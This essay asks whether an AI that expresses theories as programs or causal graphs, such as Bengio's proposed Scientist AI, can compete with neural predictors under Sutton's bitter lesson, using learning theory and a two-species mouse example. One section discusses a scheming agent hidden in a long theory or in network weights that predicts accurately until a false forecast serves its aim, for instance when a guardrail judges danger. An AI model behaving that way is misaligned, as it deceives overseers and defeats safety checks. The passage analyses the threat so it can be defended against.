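# The Bitter Lesson and Explicit Scientific Theories: Can a Scientist AI That Writes Programs or Causal Graphs Stay Competitive?

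## Scientific world models and the proposal for a scientist AI

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen, including what would happen if someone changed something. A driver's mental street map is a world model, and so are the equations astronomers use to compute planetary orbits. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, AI researchers took up the idea eagerly. In the late 1960s, a system named SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table using a handmade world model. Handmade models did not scale up to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. World models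 came back in another form with deep learning, in which training adjusts a large neural network's numerical weights to fit data and nobody writes the model down.

Scientists write down their world models as explicit theories, which people can read and can run or query part by part. An explicit theory can be a program, a set of equations or a causal graph. An unstructured predictor is a neural network that engineers train to predict, without requiring it to express its knowledge as a readable theory. Today's most capable AI systems are unstructured predictors at their core. Some safety researchers would like powerful AI to explain the world through explicit theories instead. The obvious objection is the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

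### One small system in three forms

Suppose that two species of mice, A and B, live on an island and share a supply of seeds. Their diets overlap in part, so that a mouse of species B takes about half as much food from species A as another A mouse would. A naturalist counts both species once a year and usually finds about 600 of each. Here is a short program for the island:

```
each year:
    food_A = 1 - (A + 0.5*B) / 900
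    food_B = 1 - (B + 0.5*A) / 900
    A = A + 0.4 * A * food_A
    B = B + 0.4 * B * food_B
```

food_A is the share of A's food that is left over. Species A grows by at most 40 percent a year while food_A is above zero. With 600 mice of each species, both shares are zero and the counts stay constant. A reader can see every assumption in the program, including that the species affect each other only by eating, that the overlap is 0.5, and that weather and disease have no effect. A computer can run the program from any starting counts. To see what happens when someone removes species B, one sets B to zero and runs the program. A rises from 600 to 680 in the first year, reaches about 860 after five years, and levels off at 900.

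That forecast may be wrong. If B mice bury seeds that later sprout, removing these mice could harm species A, and the program leaves out this effect. But a critic who knows about the buried seeds can see the omission, add a line for it and run the program again.

The program can also easily be extended to represent uncertainty. If the growth rate is drawn at random each year instead of fixed at 0.4, to represent good and bad weather, the result is a probabilistic program. Such a program includes random choices and defines a probability for every possible observation, which here is a series of counts. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposes probabilistic programs as a general way to represent world models. The program encodes beliefs about how the world works, the user adds evidence and a question, and the computer calculates the probability of each answer.

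A causal graph of the same island consists of variables and arrows, and each variable depends directly only on those that point to it. Arrows run from this year's A and B to the food left for A, and from that food and this year's A to next year's A. The arrows for species B mirror these. The graph shows that B affects A only through food, which implies a testable prediction that removing B would make no difference to A if a keeper held the food left for A constant. Removing B is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. To trace its effects, a reader deletes the arrows that lead into B, fixes B at zero and follows the arrows that lead out. This shows that A may change and by what route, but not how much it will change or whether it will go up or down. To run as a simulation, the graph also needs a rule for each variable, such as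 the lines of the program above.

A neural network for the island forecasts next year's counts from those of the past few years. It has thousands of weights, none of which obviously stands for food or for the overlap in diet. It runs at once, and in ordinary years it may well forecast better than the short program, because it can pick up patterns that the naturalist never thought of, such as a disease that follows crowded winters. It will also give a forecast if B's count is set to zero, but the record contains no year without B, so training did little to constrain that forecast. Suppose that droughts lasting several years have occasionally reduced both species. Low counts of B then coincide with low counts of A, and a network that has fitted this pattern may forecast that A will fall when B is removed, when in fact A would rise.

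Researchers have seen this kind of failure in larger systems. A team from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. Quanta Magazine reports that its performance collapsed when the team blocked 1 percent of the streets at random, which would be unlikely if the network had contained a consistent street map. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on networks trained on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the researchers found no sign of Newton's mechanics when they probed them. Both results show that a network trained on a narrow task can predict well without a coherent theory, but they don't show that networks never acquire one. A network trained on many islands, including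 some that had lost a species, might also predict the mice correctly.

### The Scientist AI

The best-known proposal for an AI built around theories is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part proposes theories of cause and effect and gives each a weight, its posterior probability, which is the probability of the theory after one has taken the data into account. The other part takes a question and computes the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. Say that a theory in which the mice compete for food has a posterior probability of 0.8 and a theory in which a disease drives both counts has 0.2. If these theories put the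 chance that A rises after B's removal at 0.9 and 0.3, the system should answer 0.78. It is to have no goals: it learns from a fixed body of data, no reward depends on what its answers bring about, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next. Besides helping scientists, it could act as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The system is still under construction. LawZero, the nonprofit organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

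The proposed scientist AI consists mostly of neural networks. One network writes the candidate theories, and another does the inference, which means getting from theories to answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the core of the system as "a neural net with some extra apparatus around it".

The reason is that a theory can be short even when its consequences take an enormous amount of computation to work out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code but which takes a large neural network to play well. The equations of physics are also brief, yet no computer can use them to work out the properties of a molecule exactly. The mouse program is easy to run forward, but people mostly want to infer causes from outcomes. If species A shrank by a third last year, was the cause a disease, a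 poor crop of seeds or an invasion of B mice? An exact answer requires weighing every combination of unobserved circumstances, and just twenty circumstances that may or may not have held give over a million combinations.

Amortized inference is a way around this. Engineers train a network in advance to quickly give the answers that a slow search or calculation would give. They generate training examples by running the theory many times under random circumstances, then train the network to guess the circumstances from the outcome. Bengio and Hu point out in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that only computing power limits the number of these generated examples. An inference network can therefore grow very large without overfitting (memorising its examples instead of learning the pattern behind them). Real data are scarcer, but this scheme needs them only to determine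 which theory is right.

This part of a Scientist AI can therefore use more computation in the same way as any other large network. The choice between "explicit" and "neural" concerns only the theory. Bengio and Hu do not even insist on an explicit theory; their world model could itself be a neural network that scores how well an answer fits a question. Even a system with explicit theories is only partly readable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that the most precise answer to a question will generally remain uninterpretable, much as a physicist who knows the equations of flowing water also makes quick guesses about it and may be unable to put them into words. But if a question is small enough for the slow calculation, anyone can run the explicit theory and check the network's answer against the result.

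### Why a safety project would want explicit theories

The simplest reason to want explicit world models is that people can inspect them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can never give high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper calls for a proof that the system keeps within agreed limits, or at least a computed bound on the probability of harm. Both require a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and the guarantee is only as good as that description, so somebody has to be able to check it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models among its research directions but warns that they remain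 hard to construct.

A designer can also control how long an explicit theory is. In the 2025 design for the Scientist AI, a theory starts out with a probability that halves with every extra bit in its description, before any data come in. For a theory T that takes L bits to write down,

posterior probability of T ∝ 2^(−L) × probability of the data according to T.

A theory that is ten bits longer than another starts with a prior probability 1,024 times lower. Bengio and his co-authors penalize long theories in this way but do not exclude them. A hard cap on length would restrict the hypothesis class, the set of theories that a learning system can consider, and they want that class to be rich enough to contain the truth.

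Length matters because a long theory could hide a scheming agent, one that pursues its own aims and behaves as its overseers expect until it gains more by doing otherwise. A theory containing such an agent could in principle fit all past data. Its forecasts would be right for years, and then wrong in the one case where a false forecast served the agent's aim, for example when a guardrail had to judge whether an action was dangerous. In an unstructured predictor, nobody would know where to look for the agent. The mouse program is too short to hide such an agent, because a reader would notice the lines needed for a goal, a means of comparing outcomes with it and a rule for when to stop being accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues in terms of probability that instructions for an agent add bits, which lowers the theory's starting probability, and that the agent's scheming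 uses computation the inference network needs for accurate prediction. The same passage calls for more research into the threat.

The caution is justified because better predictions can offset the penalty for length. A theory that is ten bits longer makes up for its length if it makes each of a thousand observations just 0.7 percent more probable, and a theory of the whole world would be tested on far more than a thousand observations. The argument also assumes that the agent is an addition to a theory that already works. If the theory's good forecasts came from the agent's own reasoning, the theory would need the agent, and the length penalty would not single it out. Theories about people need agents in them anyway, because nobody can forecast an election or a price war without modelling people who plan and deceive. A reader would therefore have to distinguish a description of a schemer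 from an agent that is actually scheming.

Writing a theory as a program also does not guarantee that anyone can understand it. A programming language general enough for science can express any computation, including a neural network written out as a list of weights. The Scientist AI proposal allows something close to this: if no compact explanation turns up, a theory may, as a last resort, contain the parameters of a learned predictor. Causal graphs have the same problem, since the rule attached to a variable can be arbitrarily complicated. A long enough program can contain an agent, and a reader is unlikely to find it in a million lines. The inference network's weights could also contain an optimizer that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers on which safety depends. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) names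 this as a remaining concern.

The safety benefit therefore depends on theories that are short, or at least made of parts small enough to check. Some knowledge may not take this form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. Likewise, there may be no short theory of an island with hundreds of species that forecasts as well as a network does, in which case a developer who insists on a theory will fall behind one who uses the network. The competitiveness tax is the capability, computation or time that a developer gives up by using a safer design instead of the best available one. How large would this tax be for an AI that had to write its theories as programs or causal graphs, and would it shrink or grow as computation became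 cheaper?

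## What the bitter lesson claims, and whether it covers scientific theories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One of its founders, Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and drew a general conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers who wait a little longer than one research project have vastly more of it.
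2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the knowledge ends up holding back further progress.
3. Search (trying many possibilities and keeping the best) and learning go on improving as computation grows, apparently without limit.
4. In practice researchers must choose. Time spent on one approach is lost to the other, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.
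5. Builders should therefore supply methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the system.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, because without it a builder could put in knowledge now and add computation later. Sutton grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other". In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why nobody could start from human knowledge and then scale. Sutton answered that this had always turned out badly because people get locked into their approach, though he said he was speculating about the reason.

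Sutton's evidence is historical. In chess, most researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, and in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

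Gains from built-in knowledge level off partly because experts can't state everything they know. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a 1970s medical program whose builders asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out everything the doctors couldn't put into words.

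Sutton's four success stories do not show how often built-in knowledge has remained competitive. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gives some counterexamples in his notes on the essay. Mathematicians' insights have sped up the factoring of large integers far more than faster chips have. Nobody makes a pocket calculator or an operating system by training a neural network to behave like one. (A language model may now write much of the code, but the product is still code.) Even chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by some 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One such feature, the value of a rook behind a pawn that may soon capture another pawn, mattered in the second game of the match.

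DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess without any such features and became far stronger than any human. So Sutton was right about chess in the end. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware, and he complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. The date matters to a developer whose safer design has to compete this year. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about one period of seventy years and need not hold for the next seventy.

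### Content, constraint and format

Does the argument apply to an AI that must write its theories as programs? AI researchers use the word "structure" for three different things, and the example of the island with two species of mice can help distinguish them.

Content is knowledge that somebody writes in by hand. If the naturalist types in the growth equations and the dietary overlap of 0.5, the system has nothing left to discover. A constraint rules out some answers in advance but leaves the system to learn the equations and numbers. For example, a modeller who believes the two species are interchangeable could impose a symmetry by building a network that always swaps its two forecasts when someone swaps the two counts. A format specifies only how the system must write its theory, for instance as a program, and the system has to find the program itself.

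The methods that lost in Sutton's histories relied mainly on content. In chess and Go, though, the winning programs also contained some, because programmers had written in the rules of the game. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both used these rules to try out moves before making them. A program of the rules is an explicit theory of the game, so two of Sutton's four examples combine a short explicit world model with enormous amounts of search or learning. Bengio proposes much the same division of labour for the Scientist AI. This precedent has limits. People invented chess and already knew its rules exactly, whereas a scientist has to find the rules. DeepMind also later built MuZero, which learned its own model of each game inside a neural network and played as well as AlphaZero.

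Sutton's essay offers support both for and against building in constraints. He lists symmetries among the things that builders should not put in, yet he cites modern vision networks as a success and notes that they use convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so it responds to a cat in the corner much as it does to a cat in the middle. Human designers built in this symmetry, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *A Better Lesson* within days of Sutton's essay. He expected that a network without it would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks also argued that deep learning had moved human ingenuity into designing the network, assembling the training set and choosing the labels. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a method, including this labour and the electricity.

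His point about total cost still holds, but the example is dated. The Vision Transformer of 2020 did without convolution's built-in assumptions. Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* recounts that it set records once its makers trained it on more than 300 million images. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports that Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher, expects learned representations to go further and replace even the standard description of a camera's position and orientation.

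Physicists report a different experience. Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist who has used machine learning extensively, on lattice field theory, which calculates how particles behave on a grid of points. Cranmer said that such problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. On that view, the lesson would not cover a good part of physics, but it would cover more of psychology and medicine.

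Sutton's advice seems to allow explicit formats for theories, such as programs, though his essay does not discuss them. He wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A general-purpose programming language neither contains nor rules out any law of ecology, so a system that uses large amounts of computation to search for programs is arguably doing what Sutton recommends.

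Some of his later work supports this reading. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) cite AlphaProof as an early example of the AI they want. This DeepMind system learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of them written by human mathematicians, and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It must write every proof in a formal language, so a machine can check the proof and reward a correct one. Silver and Sutton also think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and they name symbolic computation among the possible alternatives. In a talk covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton described discovery as producing variants, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He counted both AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code as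 capable of true discovery. A loop that writes candidate programs and scores them against data fits his description of discovery well.

Sutton told Patel that general methods such as search and learning had "totally won" against symbolic methods, which seems to count against this reading. But he was contrasting them with systems whose power came from human knowledge, so he again seems to have had content in mind, not symbolic form. The old symbolic systems combined the two, because people wrote both the symbols and the rules that connected them.

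A format can still build in assumptions about the subject. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, starts from a list of permitted symbols. Miles Cranmer (2025), a researcher who works on such methods, describes using symbolic mathematics as a bias towards the ideas from which people have built physics. If a programming language had a ready-made instruction for competition between species, the mouse program would shrink to a line or two. A system that penalizes long theories would then favour the competition explanation over the buried-seed explanation before it had seen any data. With causal graphs, a person who fixes the variables in advance as A, B and food has already decided most of what the theory can be about.

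### Why programs are harder to search than weights

The best reply to this defence of formats is that the format also determines how efficiently a computer can search. Engineers train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure the network's error on some examples and calculate how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. A single calculation covers every weight, even if there are billions, and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. The engineers then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process.

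Gradient descent could also tune the numbers in the mouse program, such as the growth rate of 0.4. But it cannot add a line about buried seeds, because it works in small steps and a program either has the line or lacks it. The program's error may show that something is wrong, but not which line is missing. A computer therefore has to write candidate programs and test them.

With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, there are 20^30, or about 10^39, candidate strings of 30 symbols, and the mouse program is longer than that. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need more than 10^22 years to test them all. Each additional symbol multiplies the number of strings by 20, so computation has to double more than four times to lengthen the search by one symbol. Blind search through programs is a completely general method and can use any amount of computation, but each doubling extends the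 search so little that cheaper chips would hardly help.

The computation needed for search in chess also grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, but search still succeeded there. A chess program that looks one move further usually plays better, so every increase in computation brought some improvement. A search for scientific theories may not improve as steadily, because half of a correct theory may predict no better than no theory at all.

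Sutton's third premise is therefore the one that matters for explicit theories. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that most advances in AI came from inventing new kinds of structure that could make use of more computation. The simple networks of the 1990s could not have learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, however much computation they received. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, likewise far outdid the older recurrent networks. If that is right, a format's success depends on how much accuracy it gains from each extra unit of computation, and a program can be as general as a network and still lose to it. Miles Cranmer says symbolic regression is "really, really computationally expensive" but would be perfect with infinite resources. A believer in the bitter lesson could find this encouraging, but only if the results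 improve fast enough as computation grows.

However, a language model that has read a great deal of code and science can guide the search by proposing whole lines that make sense. Engineers can improve this model by gradient descent, while the theories it writes stay readable. How much of the gap this closes is an empirical question.

Gradient descent also has a weakness that a search for short programs may avoid. Sutton pointed out to Patel that it finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work on new ones. The network that links low counts of A with low counts of B after droughts may work only on the problems it has seen. Cranmer reports that equations from symbolic regression, by contrast, tend to predict better outside the range of their data. The search may therefore be worth the extra computation, at least where people need forecasts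 about untried interventions.

### Language models and the supply of data

The bitter lesson does not obviously favour large language models, the main rivals of an AI that writes theories. Sutton told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but also put in lots of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the computational linguist Anna Rogers goes further and argues that scaling has made AI more dependent on handmade knowledge. Builders used to write hundreds of patterns by hand, and now they select hundreds of examples for each pattern.

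In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel draws a different conclusion from Sutton. He argues that human data is a useful starting point that matters less as experience accumulates. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned from human games first and still became superhuman. Language models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, which Patel thinks would have failed without human text to start from. A Scientist AI whose theories come from a language model would rely on the same starting point, so this dispute does not distinguish it from its rivals.

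Sutton would probably object to the Scientist AI on other grounds too. Hu Hanyan (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"), reports a speech in Shanghai in which Sutton described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as details of one particular world, which an agent should discover for itself. He called it extremely narrow to think of a world model as a low-level physics simulator. In his view, a world model should be able to answer questions such as whether someone would be happy in a new job, and nobody knows how to write a short program that does this. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. The Scientist AI's inference network would learn largely from examples generated by its own theories, so errors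 in the theories would pass into the network. Only new observations could correct those errors, but the 2025 design learns from a fixed dataset.

Observations may be the scarcest resource of all. Sutton's first premise is about computation, which in chess and Go also produces data, because a program can keep playing against itself. *Import AI 143* (Clark, 2019) summarises a reply to Sutton that focuses on data, by Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam. Welling wrote that builders with enough data need not impose much human knowledge on a model, but those without enough have to use such knowledge to fill the gaps. His example was self-driving cars, which cannot collect examples of every situation and so benefit from some built-in understanding of physics. Many sciences are also short of data. The naturalist on the island gets one new count of each species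 a year, however cheap computers become.

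## What learning theory predicts about restricting the hypotheses

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a system can generalise from limited examples, makes Welling's point about scarce data more precise. It splits a learner's error into two parts. Suppose that the naturalist considers only theories in which the mice affect each other by eating. If B mice also bury seeds that later feed species A, even the best of these theories will make mistakes, and more data will not remove them. This is approximation error, which arises when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. The naturalist also has only a few decades of counts, so an unusual run of years may make a dietary overlap of 0.6 look better than the true 0.5. This is estimation error, which arises when there are too few data to pick out the best theory in the class. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning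 theory and Occam's razor*, writes the split as a sum:

error of the chosen theory = error of the best theory in the class + (error of the chosen theory − error of the best theory in the class).

Enlarging the class can only lower the approximation error, but it usually raises the estimation error, because more theories will fit the data by chance. Statisticians measure the richness of a class by its capacity, roughly the number of observations its theories could fit whatever the outcomes. The standard upper limit on estimation error is proportional to √(capacity/n), where n is the number of observations. For the same n, a class with 16 times the capacity has a limit four times as high.

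### How long a wrong restriction can help

Suppose a restricted class has an estimation error of 1/√n, and a free class that contains the truth has an estimation error of 4/√n. If the restricted class rests on a wrong assumption, it also has an approximation error of 0.05.

| Observations (n) | Restricted, wrong assumption: 0.05 + 1/√n | Free: 4/√n | Restricted, right assumption: 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
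| 100 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 3,600 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

If the assumption is wrong, the restricted class predicts better up to n = 3,600 and worse after that, because its error can never fall below 0.05. A naturalist who counts the mice once a year would forecast better with the wrong assumption for 3,600 years. A company with a million records is well past the crossover and would forecast better without it.

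If the assumption is right, the curves never cross, and the free class always needs 16 times as many observations to reach the same error. The gap widens if the restriction also improves the exponent, for example so that error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The restricted class then has an error of 0.1 with 10 observations and 0.01 with 100. To match these errors, the free class needs 1,600 and 160,000 observations.

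Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps at first and later holds back progress applies when that knowledge restricts the hypotheses with a wrong assumption. Deep Blue's expert features relied on such assumptions, since any rule of thumb about the value of a rook has exceptions. AlphaZero lost nothing by having the rules of chess built in, because those rules have no exceptions. The bitter lesson also depends on data continuing to arrive, because a wrong assumption only puts a developer behind once there is enough data for a less restricted system to do better.

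Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, worked out a crossover exactly for a simple learning problem. Each observation was a list of 12 numbers arranged in a ring, and the task was to learn a linear rule that turned it into another such list, with some noise. The restricted learner assumed that the rule treated every position on the ring alike, which left 12 numbers to learn. The free learner had 144. The true rule departed from the symmetry by an amount ε. For noise of size σ and a ring of d positions, the crossover comes at

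n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula puts the crossover at 3,300 observations, and the median in simulations was 3,357. Halving ε quadruples the crossover, so an assumption that is nearly right can stay useful even with many observations. Partial restrictions were never the best choice when the departure from symmetry had no pattern. But when the true rule nearly obeyed a weaker symmetry, a learner that assumed only that symmetry did best with between about 80 and 2,500 observations.

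Learning theory also quantifies the advantage of a correct assumption. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied a standard method for fitting smooth functions to data. They found that building in a symmetry with a finite number of transformations multiplies the effective number of observations by that number. If the two species of mice really were interchangeable, for example, each year would give the naturalist two examples of the same rule, in effect doubling the data. A continuous symmetry such as rotation removes whole dimensions from the problem, which improves the exponent relating error to the amount of data. By their formula, for a fairly smooth function of six dimensions (smoothness 4 in their notation), a tenfold cut in error takes about 56 times the data, or about 24 times if a symmetry removes three of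 the dimensions. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, offer the intuition that learning narrows down a hypothesis class, and a model with the right symmetry starts from a smaller one.

The restriction has to be right or nearly right. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a comparison that varied only whether the assumed symmetry matched the task, with computation and the strength of the constraint held fixed, and found that the mismatched symmetry did harm. In the worked example, raising the approximation error from 0.05 to 0.5 would bring the crossover forward to 36 observations.

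### A penalty for length instead of a ban

A designer can also discourage long theories without forbidding them, as the Scientist AI's length prior does. Such a prior works because few theories can have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that at most 2^k theories can have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

A theory that predicts wrongly in more than 5 percent of cases has a chance of less than 0.95^n of making no mistake in n independent observations. The chance that any such theory of up to k bits fits all n observations is therefore below 2^k × 0.95^n. With k = 300, perhaps the length of the mouse program in a compact notation, about 4,200 observations bring this chance below 5 percent. If the true theory has no more than 300 bits and the data contain no noise, a learner that picks the shortest theory consistent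 with the data will then very probably be right at least 95 percent of the time.

The amount of data needed depends on the length of the true theory, not on how many theories the language can express. Yang and his co-authors call this the "sweet lesson". If every theory in a class has the same starting probability, a class a million times larger requires only 20 more bits. A language can therefore be broad without requiring much more data, as long as it keeps the good theories short.

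This makes a universal programming language attractive, because it can express every computable theory. A long theory starts with a tiny but nonzero probability. If the true theory takes L bits, its weight in the average over theories is at least 2^(−L), so the average assigns the whole record at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the true theory does. For a 300-bit theory and 3,600 observations, the penalty is at most a twelfth of a bit per observation.

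Sterkenburg defends a related method, structural risk minimization, in which the learner chooses from a series of increasingly rich hypothesis classes. It minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty that grows with the class's capacity and shrinks with more data. In the worked example, such a learner would start with the restricted class and move to the free one once it had enough data to justify the move, so nobody would have to know beforehand whether the assumption was right.

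The length of a theory must include the digits of its numbers. Sterkenburg gives the example of sine waves with a single adjustable number, the frequency. The formula is short, but the class has infinite capacity because a suitable frequency can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in any way. The information that seems missing from the formula is in the digits of the frequency.

All the guarantees based on independent observations assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Removing species B violates this assumption, and a preference for short theories can then make predictions worse. Yang and colleagues trained two transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. The free model received the whole written calculation so far, while the restricted model received only the current subproblem, which was all it needed. Both were nearly perfect on new expressions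 like those in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the restricted model got 99.6 percent right and the free model 14.2 percent. The free model could represent the correct rule, but it could also use shortcuts, such as copying a visible number that happened to equal the answer during training. A length penalty favours a shortcut over the true rule whenever the shortcut is shorter and fits the data.

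A causal graph imposes a similar restriction. On the island, the rule for next year's A cannot use B as an input, so it cannot include a direct link between low B and low A. This protection depends on the graph being correct. If the graph leaves out droughts, the rule for food could still fit the misleading pattern.

### A network's weights are also a program

Requiring hypotheses to be programs in a universal language excludes nothing, since a program can simply list a network's weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a precise version of this for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. Any such network can be converted into a program whose length is mainly the bits needed to record where the nonzero weights are, about 30 bits per weight if a billion are nonzero. Conversely, any program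 that always finishes can be converted into such a network. As functions get more complex, the smallest total weight a network needs to compute one grows in proportion to L/log L, where L is the length of the function's shortest program.

The equivalence weakens the case for explicit theories in another way. Engineers routinely train networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Musat's result implies that the best possible solution under a well-chosen penalty is about as compressed as the one a length prior would select. An unstructured predictor may therefore get much of the benefit of preferring simple theories without writing any down. Ordinary training may not find that solution, but the result might help explain why large networks do better than their number of weights suggests. They can memorise large amounts of random noise, yet once the weights outnumber the training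 examples, adding more weights tends to improve predictions on new data. The free class's error of 4/√n may then be too pessimistic for modern networks. If so, the crossover would come earlier, which would favour the bitter lesson.

A program format therefore restricts the hypotheses only if the designer also limits the length of the theories or their building blocks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly argues that finding a "world model" inside a neural network means little if the function that reads it out can be arbitrarily complex. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that writes theories as programs and multiplies each program's error by a constant factor for every step in the program. If the factor were 1.1, an extra step would have to cut the error by more than 9 percent to be worth adding.

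Enough data can overcome a penalty of this kind, so guaranteeing readability requires a hard limit, which can bring back approximation error. Suppose the island had 300 species and each had its own effect on every other. The theory would need 89,700 numbers, or about 900,000 bits at ten bits each. A cap of 100,000 bits would exclude it, and unless some shorter theory did as well, the forecasts would stop improving, like those in the wrong-assumption column. Without the cap, the system could eventually find the theory, but nobody would read it from beginning to end. It would still be far easier to check than 89,700 unlabelled weights, because a reader could look up how any two species affect each other. So a limit on building blocks may reduce accuracy less than a limit on length, and keep much of the safety benefit.

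### The cost of finding a theory and using it

The two-part split assumes that the learner finds the theory that best fits the data. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet add a third part, optimization error, which arises when computing time runs out before the search is finished. They show that a crude search can lead to better predictions than an exact one when computing time is the limit and data are plentiful. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, is a poor way to find the exact minimum, but it processes more examples in the same time.

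The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length, and program search has no approximation that takes equally little computation. The number of causal graphs grows even faster with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18.

An unfinished search can make a correct restriction look wrong. Suppose a class of programs contains the true theory, but the search runs out of budget with an optimization error of 0.05. The total error is then 0.05 + 1/√n, the same as if the class excluded the true theory and had an approximation error of 0.05. More computation or a better search would lower the optimization error but not an approximation error. A developer who sees only that the programs have stopped improving cannot tell whether the language excludes the true theory or the search has missed it.

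Using a theory can take a lot of computation too. If a causal graph is a chain of 100 variables with two values each, a computer can make an inference from it in a few hundred steps. If the graph is densely connected, the computer may have to consider up to 2^100 combinations of values. No known method is fast for every graph, and computer scientists doubt that one exists, because causal graphs can encode logic puzzles that they expect have no fast solution.

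Bengio and Hu compare amortized inference to a scientist who practises solving problems for two decades and then answers hard questions much faster. Training the network in advance moves the computation earlier without eliminating it, and a limited network can distort the choice of theories. If the network cannot compute what a theory implies, it may underestimate how well the theory fits the data, and a rougher theory with simpler consequences may receive a higher posterior probability. This can be a sensible compromise, as when chemists use approximate rules for large molecules instead of the full equations of quantum mechanics.

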